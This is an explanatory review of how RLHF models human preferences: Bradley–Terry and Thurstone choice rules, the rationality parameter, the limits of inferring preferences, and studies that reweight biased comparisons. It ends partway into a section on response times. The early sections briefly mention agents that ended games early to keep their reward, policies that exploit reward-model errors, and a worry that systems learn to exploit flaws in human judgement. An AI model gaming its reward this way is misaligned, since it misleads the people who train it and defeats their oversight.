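# Modelling human preferences with reinforcement learning, cognitive science and user modelling

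## The three fields and the problem they share

Preference modelling uses people's choices to infer what they want, which can't be observed directly. A diner who orders soup may like it better than salad, but may also have misread the menu, copied a friend or taken whatever came first on the list. To infer the diner's preference from the order, a model has to assume something about how people choose, and different assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same order.

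Developers of language models meet this problem on a large scale. They pay annotators to compare or rate a model's answers, and use those judgements to set the target for further training. This requires a rule for turning choices into values. Three research fields have worked on parts of such a rule, with only occasional contact.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a thermostat as the simplest case. The system reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. It switches at random at first, but over many attempts it settles on a policy, a rule for acting, that earns more points. A designer can write that reward in one line. Nobody has managed the same for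 "a helpful answer" or "a kind tone", and a rough substitute often leads to behaviour the designer didn't want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples, including agents that ended a game early because they lost points by continuing to play.

Cognitive science studies how people perceive, remember, judge and decide. It contributes cognitive models, which are formal accounts of the mental steps that produce a judgement or choice. Researchers can test these models against people's behaviour. A model might specify what a person looks at first, what they compare it with and when they stop deliberating, and then predict how often they will choose each option and how long they will take. Although RL has powerful methods for pursuing a goal, it offers little explanation of the person who supplied that goal.

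A user model is a system's representation of one person's goals, knowledge, abilities or preferences, which the system updates as the person interacts with it. A tutoring program tracks which kinds of problem a pupil gets wrong, and a recommender estimates a viewer's taste from which films they finished and which they abandoned. User modelling focuses mostly on how people differ, whereas much of cognitive science looks for regularities that hold across people.

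### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that brings the three fields together. It is a form of RL in which the system learns its reward from people's judgements of its behaviour, often choices between two answers. The standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022, some months before ChatGPT.

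At first, a language model can only continue text. When Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and the calendar for 2009. Before starting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train the model on example answers, roughly 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT recipe, until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

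The developers have the model generate two or more responses to a prompt. They prefer to use a recent version of the model they are training, because models write differently and comparisons of one model's answers transfer imperfectly to another's. Annotators with written instructions then mark which response is better. Some interfaces offer two buttons, and others offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes an early scale from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, with eight points and no tie. For training, developers usually reduce each of these ratings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, discarding whatever the annotator reported about the strength of the preference.

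Next comes the reward model: a model, trained on human judgements, that gives an answer a score which RL then tries to raise. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number. To fit it, developers need a formula that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

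$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad answers.

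Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the developers adjust the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison they minimise

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it one point below, so training corrects the model more in the second case. InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model this way, using comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. The resulting scores stand in for latent utility, the unobserved value that a person is assumed to attach to an option.

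In the last step the language model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an RL algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts into text quite unlike anything the annotators compared, where the scores are unreliable. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

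$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it was before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to where it began, including its original errors, while a small $\lambda$ leaves it room to exploit errors in the reward.

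The weak point is in the middle of this chain. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose answer A, which the formula turns into a gap of 1. Every annotator may lean slightly towards A and might waver on a second look. Or 73 of them may firmly want A and 27 just as firmly want B, in which case nobody holds the mild preference that the reward model has learned. Or the two answers may be equally good, but A is longer and tired annotators mistook length for quality. The gap and the training that follows are the same in all three cases. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert adds that optimisation amplifies subtle biases in the data into the model's behaviour. A misreading of the choices can therefore grow during training.

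### How the fields met

The idea behind the reward model is almost a century old and comes from psychology. Nineteenth-century psychophysicists studied sensation by asking people which of two weights felt heavier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an explanation for why the answers vary. Each object produces an impression that fluctuates around an average, and the person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The distance between the averages can then be estimated from how often people choose one object over the other. The argument doesn't require a physical scale, and Thurstone soon applied the method to how serious people think various crimes are.

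The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It serves much the same purpose as Thurstone's but uses the formula above instead of his bell curves. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce used a single axiom to derive a rule of the same form for any number of options. By the end of the 1950s, psychologists and statisticians had the mathematics that a reward model needs, about sixty years before anyone fitted one to a language model.

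The approach taken in economics and engineering has different origins. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told readers to weigh a good by its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem of 1947. The theorem holds that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. RL took its equations from control theory and the word "reward" from experiments on animal learning.

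Lambert and colleagues object that RLHF combines ideas from these fields too casually. A cost in control theory is something like the energy a machine consumes. A reward in classical RL is a fixed function that gives the same amount for the same action in the same situation. Human preferences, however, change with time and context. Annotators' judgements may shift as they compare hundreds of pairs in a row, but training treats each judgement as independent. In his lecture, Lambert goes further and claims that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

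That claim is sweeping and may slightly misidentify the problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about choices between gambles, while annotators compare two fixed answers. But the RL step maximises an average score, so it treats a 50% chance of an answer scoring 2, and otherwise one scoring 0, as equal to a certain answer scoring 1. The scores alone don't justify this. They reflect how often annotators chose one answer over another, as Thurstone's scales do, but the RL step uses them as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

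RL met the study of human choice more directly in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse RL starts from observed behaviour, such as a driver's steering, and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary RL starts from a reward and learns behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with the inverse approach: many different rewards fit the same behaviour, good demonstrations are hard to obtain, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Early versions also assumed that the demonstrator acted more or less optimally.

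Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman dropped that last assumption in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their simulated agents may hold false beliefs, and may discount the future in a way that makes them abandon their own plans. For example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. An algorithm that assumes consistent planning has to treat the doughnut as the person's settled preference or as noise. One that allows for temptation can infer that the person wanted the healthy meal and planned badly. Similarly, if someone walks to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed, an algorithm that allows for false beliefs can infer that they wanted to eat there. The researchers also asked human participants to infer preferences from the same observations. Like the model, the participants explained choices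 by systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

Preference inference can draw on cognitive science to account for error, ignorance and temptation. Each choice then reveals less about what a person prefers, because it has more possible explanations, so the algorithm needs more observations or stronger prior assumptions to reach a conclusion.

RLHF grew out of a different line of research. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based RL, in which people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. Later researchers usually cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people choose between short clips of a program playing Atari games. They trained a reward predictor on those choices and trained the program to increase the predicted reward while people made further comparisons. From 2019, researchers applied the procedure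 to language models, first for limited tasks such as summarising and then for general assistants.

RLHF adopted the Bradley–Terry formula but not the fallible planner of Evans and his colleagues. In his lecture, Lambert calls inverse RL "oddly absent" from RLHF practice, and Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged. That seems right but incomplete. A comparison takes a moment to collect and the formula fits in one line of code, while a model of someone's mistaken beliefs has to specify what those beliefs might be. There is no obvious way to list them when a chatbot's answers can be about any topic.

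### Who asked for joint work

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, made the most explicit appeal. The title refers to the standard assumption that people choose better options more often but otherwise err at random. For two options, this amounts to the Bradley–Terry model. Lindner and El-Assady argue that the assumption is too simple and that models of feedback should have three properties.

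Models of human feedback should be personal, because an expert can demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge, and a conscientious person may evaluate differently from a careless one. They should be contextual, because a doctor checking a medical system will probably take more care than someone talking to a phone. They should also be dynamic, because people learn, tire and lose interest during the interaction, while most models stay the same. The paper poses eighteen research questions based on these requirements, such as which personality factors are measurable and matter for feedback, and how far a system should trust a given user's responses. It invites psychologists, behavioural scientists, neuroscientists, sociologists, philosophers and communication researchers to help answer them.

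Lindner and El-Assady give several reasons why this had not happened already. They think neuroscience is too fine-grained for this purpose, and that cognitive psychology often studies questions too broad to yield a usable model. Simple assumptions also make learning tractable, so more realistic ones will probably make RL harder. They found more advanced models of people in research on recommender systems, but most were tied to one application. Their paper is a position statement with no experiments. It makes a good case that the usual assumption is false, but does not show how much a better one would improve a trained system.

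Lambert and colleagues instead ask chiefly for openness about what reward models contain. They want developers to report who the annotators are, whether paid workers follow the instructions or their own values, and whether disagreement between annotators counts as noise or as information. They cite published figures that put agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75%. Agreement in that range could mean that the reward model is poor, or that people disagree with each other and no single score could satisfy them all. The paper proposes tests, documentation and public scrutiny of reward models. Better theories of choice would help to interpret the results, but they are not central to the paper's programme.

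The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues mainly describes the field rather than arguing for change. It places RLHF between artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction, and lists the use of psychological insights to improve feedback among the field's recent advances. It counts corrections, advice, ordinary language and unintentional signals as feedback, as well as comparisons. It also records a disputed worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. If that worry is sound, knowing which errors people make is part of the training problem. In *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, a talk at a workshop on behavioural machine learning, Kirk made the related argument that researchers should stop treating values as universal and independent of context. Kirk presented PRISM, a dataset that pairs preference ratings with detailed information about the people who gave them.

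The workshop *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* took up these appeals in Vienna on 26 July 2024. It was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. Its organisers criticised "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means, such as that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback and all hold similar opinions. They invited researchers from computational social choice (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences), behavioural psychology and economics. The workshop's site, ICML (2024), lists seven organisers: Thomas Kleine Buening of the Alan Turing Institute, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha, Harshit Sikchi and Lirong Xia. Lindner, by then at Google DeepMind, was one of the four speakers.

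The *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* followed at ICML in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. Kleine Buening organised it with Belen Martin Urcelay, Micah Carroll, Maria Teresa Parreira, Andreas Krause and Anca Dragan. This time the description named cognitive science alongside machine learning, behavioural psychology and economics. Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, listed the workshop's questions, including how to learn from diverse or synthetic feedback and how to keep a system aligned when the model of feedback is wrong.

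ICML's *call for papers* (2024) listed bounded rationality and effort in decision-making as topics. ICML's *call for papers* (2025) kept both and added RL from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgements. Neither list includes user modelling; the closest topic is recommendation systems.

The 2025 programme suggests that the invitation to psychology had limited effect. Only one of the seven contributed talks, "Deep Context-Dependent Choice Model", refers to a theory of choice in its title, and many of the posters refine training algorithms. Pyatkin's invited talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, did address the problem of the 73 annotators. She argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, which is a reason to doubt any model that treats all disagreement as error.

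*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists no third edition of the workshop. The nearest entries are a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which concerns people with differing values, and "RLxF: RL from World Feedback". This is weak evidence that interest has faded, because the two chairs chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals and sometimes passed over a returning series to make room for a new group. The subject is also now split among several workshops. NeurIPS (2026), the other large machine-learning conference, has accepted workshops for December on grounded user simulation, personalised long-term memory for AI systems, and "dynamic alignment" between people and AI, each of which covers part of what Lindner and El-Assady asked for.

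### How much training still rests on human preferences

The problem still matters because developers still train models on human preferences, though they now rely partly on other methods. For mathematics and programming, they can use RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the result is correct or the code passes its tests. This method needs no annotators, so there are no human choices to interpret. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert writes that RLHF is "now just one piece of post-training", which covers everything after the initial training on web text. He expects RL's share of computing to keep rising and sees verifiable rewards and reasoning as the main areas of innovation.

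Preference data is still used for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Lambert's book divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards, and describes RLHF as the main method for the second. Two well-documented training recipes combine preferences with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI used about a million preference pairs to train its open model Tülu 3, then ran RL with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, began with long RL runs on checkable problems and finished with a stage that combined verifiable rewards and preference reward models.

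Developers can also create preference pairs without asking a person to choose. In mathematics, they can automatically label a correct solution "chosen" and a wrong one "rejected". In other domains, another language model can act as the judge. Manning, which published the print edition of Lambert's book in July 2026, describes AI-generated data as "increasingly replacing human annotation". Developers can fit the Bradley–Terry formula to a model's choices as readily as to a person's, but to understand what those choices reveal, they need to know both how the model chooses and how closely its choices match those of the people it replaces.

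According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models, and as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, partly because of the cost. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Businesses still pay for human comparisons, at least for evaluation. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena, a company whose public site has people compare anonymous answers from competing models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

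## Choice rules and the assumption of random error

A choice rule is a formula that turns the utilities of the options into the probability of choosing each. The simplest rule is that people always choose the option with the highest utility. That rule can't account for an annotator who compares the same two answers twice and chooses differently, so practical choice rules allow for error. The Bradley–Terry model is one such rule, and researchers have derived it from two different starting points.

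### Luce's axiom and the product rule

Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are in the choice set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, if diners who can order soup, salad or pasta choose soup twice as often as salad, the axiom requires that they still do so when the kitchen runs out of pasta, and on any other menu that offers both soup and salad.

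The formula follows in a few steps, provided that people choose every option at least occasionally. Pick one option as a yardstick and give each option $a$ a value $v(a)$, equal to the odds of choosing it over the yardstick. If people choose soup over the yardstick at odds of 4 to 1, and salad at 2 to 1, then they choose soup twice as often as salad when all three are on offer. By the axiom, they do the same in every other choice set. The ratio of two options' probabilities therefore always equals the ratio of their values. Since the probabilities in a choice set $S$ must add up to one,

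$$P_S(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}$$

Writing each value as $v(a) = e^{u(a)}$ and limiting the choice set to two options gives the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility $u$ as the score.

Because these odds are ratios of values, the odds of choosing answer A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, both odds are 7 to 3, so the odds of A over C must be (7/3)² ≈ 5.44, a probability of about 84%. This product rule lets developers predict comparisons that nobody made. But if annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results exactly. Experiments have found such failures when some of the options resemble each other, as the next section describes.

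### Random utility

The other derivation takes up Thurstone's idea that people have a definite utility for each option but act on a noisy impression of it. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe a family of such random utility models, which differ in the distribution they assume for the noise. A person chooses A over B when

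$$u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the errors in the two impressions. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. If they are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The probability of choosing A is then $\Phi\left((u_A - u_B)/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

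The Bradley–Terry model comes from a different curve, the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for extremes such as the highest flood of a year. A standard Gumbel error falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $d = u_A - u_B$. When A's error is $x$, A wins if B's error is below $x + d$. Averaging over all values of $x$, and substituting $t = e^{-x}$, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}} \, e^{-e^{-(x+d)}} \, dx = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1 + e^{-d})} \, dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

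In practice the two curves are hard to tell apart. With Thurstone's normal errors, the two 70% preferences above imply that A beats C 85% of the time, compared with 84% under Bradley–Terry. The gap only becomes noticeable for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C has a 1.2% chance of beating A under Bradley–Terry and a 0.5% chance under Thurstone. When the predictions are this close, Bradley–Terry is preferable because its formula is easier to compute.

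People depart from a single utility for reasons other than random error. Benavoli and Azzimonti also model people who cannot discern small differences, and people with several conflicting utilities. Some researchers drop utilities and train a function that takes both options and predicts which one a person will choose. Such a function can represent circular preferences, but it needs a lot of data to learn regularities that are built into a utility model. It also doesn't give each option a single score for RL to maximize.

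### The rationality parameter

Research on robots and RL usually writes the same rule in a form borrowed from statistical physics, under the name Boltzmann rationality:

$$P_S(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward the person is assumed to want and β is the rationality parameter. For two options, the log-odds of choosing A over B are $\beta(r_A - r_B)$, so the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models is the case β = 1. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If A is one point better than B, people choose A 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. In random utility models, β is the inverse of the spread of the Gumbel errors.

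Researchers interpret β as care, skill or the ease of the task. The formula applies to any set of choices, not only to comparisons. Someone demonstrating a task chooses among actions, and someone pressing an emergency stop chooses among stopping times. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier work nevertheless tended to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to use one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

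Choices alone cannot reveal β, because it appears only in the product $\beta r$. Suppose one annotator finds A better than B by four points but reads carelessly, with a β of 0.5, while another finds it better by one point and reads carefully, with a β of 2. Both choose A about 88% of the time, and no number of further comparisons will distinguish them.

For an ordinary reward model this does little harm. Setting β to 1 fixes the units of the score, and developers can then adjust the penalty λ to suit, since doubling every score has the same effect on the final RL step as halving λ. The value of β matters more when it varies. If one annotator's log-odds are always half another's, the two may have the same utilities and the first a β half as large. The same data would also fit two equally careful annotators, the first of whom cares half as much about the differences between options.

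### Whether behaviour can reveal both preferences and rationality

This ambiguity concerns only the strength of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour does not even reveal the direction of preferences. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", any procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, including the person's mistakes. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

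A man who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played very well, wanted nothing and moved out of habit, or wanted only to make exactly the moves he made. A suitable planner can reconcile any reward with any behaviour. Watching him play more games does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

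When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The odd explanations, such as "he wants whatever he does", come close to that minimum because they require little more than a description of what he does.

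A sensible explanation also has to specify where the person goes wrong, and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their preferences would have to give the size of that effect for each product and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible explanation to be more complex, though they support this with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. Their result about opposite preferences is firmer. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the chess player wanted to win or to lose.

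The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. Scores $r$ with β = 1 predict the same choices as scores $-r$ with β = −1. Developers rule out the second interpretation by assuming that annotators try to pick the better answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a normative assumption and regard it as the solution. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. If researchers could identify a small set of these assumptions, an algorithm might infer the rest from data.

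Ghosal and colleagues take a more practical approach, telling people which reward to pursue and then measuring how well they pursue it, so that β is the only unknown. This works if people adopt the assigned goal and make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, starting from one close to Boltzmann rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann thought an early attempt was promising, but Lindner and El-Assady later described the results of learning biases from data as mixed.

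The argument is less damaging to language-model training than it first appears, because annotators are told to choose the better answer and it is reasonable to assume that most of them try. The assumption that their mistakes are random is much harder to defend.

### What training recovers when the rule is wrong

Bradley–Terry training produces scores whether or not the data obey the product rule. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and the ones predicted from the scores, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Training recovers the real probabilities if the rule holds and the reward model is flexible enough. If the rule fails, training finds the closest approximation that the rule allows.

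That approximation depends on which pairs the developers collected. Suppose annotators choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting model gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that annotators would choose A over C 84% of the time, when they would actually do so 30% of the time.

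More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model and choices that violated it, with the same best-fitting scores in both cases. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the model and 6.6 when they did not.

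They also show that the Bradley–Terry model can represent preferences exactly if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears among the chosen answers and how often it appears among the rejected ones. Datasets in which someone produced the chosen answer by editing the rejected one break this condition. This is a warning that the model may fit them badly, but not proof, since the model can also represent some data that break the condition.

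Coverage also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82% accuracy, and the one trained on SHP reached 78%. The two trained on mainly safety-related comparisons reached 74% and 75%, although their scores separated answers more widely than the SHP model's did. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

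### Random error and systematic bias

A random error is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so it averages out over many comparisons. A systematic bias pushes in the same direction each time, so more judgements only make the biased estimate more precise. If annotators treat length as worth $b$ points, the log-odds of choosing a longer answer A over a shorter answer B become $\beta(r_A - r_B + b)$. When the shorter answer is better by less than $b$, most annotators choose the worse one.

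No positive value of β can reproduce that pattern with the true rewards. Lowering β moves every prediction closer to 50%, but the better option always stays above it. The Linda problem, an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is an example of this difficulty. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second description, although everyone who fits it also fits the first. A model that treats their mistakes as random has to rate the second answer as better.

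Adjusting β can still limit the harm from suspect choices by reducing their influence on training. Two groups have tried this, one using a separate β for each type of feedback and the other for each comparison. Disagreement between people with different values is another problem, covered in the section on user models.

### A separate β for each type of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth measuring β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Their simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid of coloured squares, where each colour carried a hidden reward. For calibration, each simulated person pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The algorithm estimated β from this feedback, then used five more pieces to estimate an unknown reward. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better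 than the default of 1 and about as well as the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option two points worse than the best one. At β = 1, the probability of this choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-2}$, or 14%, so an observer can treat it as a mistake. At β = 5, it is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and the observer will abandon the true reward for one that makes the choice look sensible. A low β makes the observer less confident, but if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still fits their choices at least as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

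They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated their chances of good outcomes. Even where it helped, an algorithm that knew the exact bias often did far better. When people were extremely short-sighted, all the candidate rewards explained their behaviour about equally well, so the true one could not be identified.

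The best type of feedback to request also depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative type from highly rational people, because a demonstration is a choice among many possible actions. Comparisons were more informative from very noisy people, because a noisy demonstrator often takes actions that reveal nothing about the reward, and a well-chosen comparison excludes those actions.

In a study with seven participants, fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the algorithm could choose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison. The study was very small, and the researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip, so it shows that the method can work with real people but not how large the benefit would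 usually be.

The method is less useful when nearly all the feedback is comparisons, as in standard RLHF. It would be more relevant if developers combined comparisons with ratings, corrections and edited answers. They would also need a substitute for the assigned rewards, perhaps comparisons whose correct answers they already know.

### A separate β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, brought the idea to language models. Before training the reward model, they have another language model judge each comparison. The judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability $D_f$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then receives its own β:

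$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D_f)}}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the judge's estimate at which β equals one half, and $k$ sets how steeply β falls as the estimate rises. In the larger experiment $\theta$ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Training uses the usual loss, with the difference between the two scores multiplied by β. When the two scores are equal, a comparison with β = 0.05 changes them about one-twentieth as much as one with β = 0.95. With $k$ this large, the method nearly deletes the comparisons that the judge rates as biased.

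The judge assesses the annotator's choice as well as the question. The Linda problem misleads most people, so a β based on the question alone would discard the good evidence from someone who answers it correctly. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on how misleading the question was, the benefit disappeared.

The researchers used two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the correct or least biased answer with a typically biased one. They simulated human annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of every four comparisons.

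With β fixed at 1, a 7-billion-parameter model called Mistral learned the majority preference and gave the correct answer to only 1.8% of the CogBias test questions. With the variable β it gave the correct answer to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. The advantage held at other levels of bias:

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, variable β |
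|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% after training. On BRU, accuracy was 49% with the variable β and about 10% with the fixed values, but the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

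These are large effects, but the experiment suits the method unusually well. Every question has a known answer, and one of the two options is biased by design. Requests for advice or a poem rarely have either property. Lindner and El-Assady had criticised B-Pref, an earlier benchmark with simulated mistakes, because it used no human data, and the same criticism applies here. Horter and colleagues compare the variable β only with fixed and random values, not with the simpler alternatives of deleting the flagged comparisons or training on the judge's own choices. It is therefore unclear how much the formula for β adds to the judge's assessments.

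A language model judge may also miss exactly the errors that annotators make, because, as Horter and colleagues note, language models pick up human biases in training. On CogBias, their judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs after they checked it against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for the biases it consistently got backwards. The method therefore still needed people who knew the right answers to check the judge.

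The results closely followed the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and calculated that the changes in β would still do more good than harm. They made this calculation on the validation pairs, without retraining a model. They also assumed that the judge errs at random, an assumption the method rejects for human annotators.

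Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they allow this only where decades of experiments have shown that people reason badly. That reply is convincing for the Linda problem, but less so for an annotator who prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one, because a judge could label this preference a bias when it is simply what the person wants.

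### Response times

Horter and colleagues mention earlier work that set β partly from signals such as the time someone spent on a comparison. Time is a promising signal because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The drift-diffusion model, a long-established cognitive model of quick decisions between two options, describes how this happens. In the model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, then chooses the corresponding option. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, $d$, with random fluctuations along the way.

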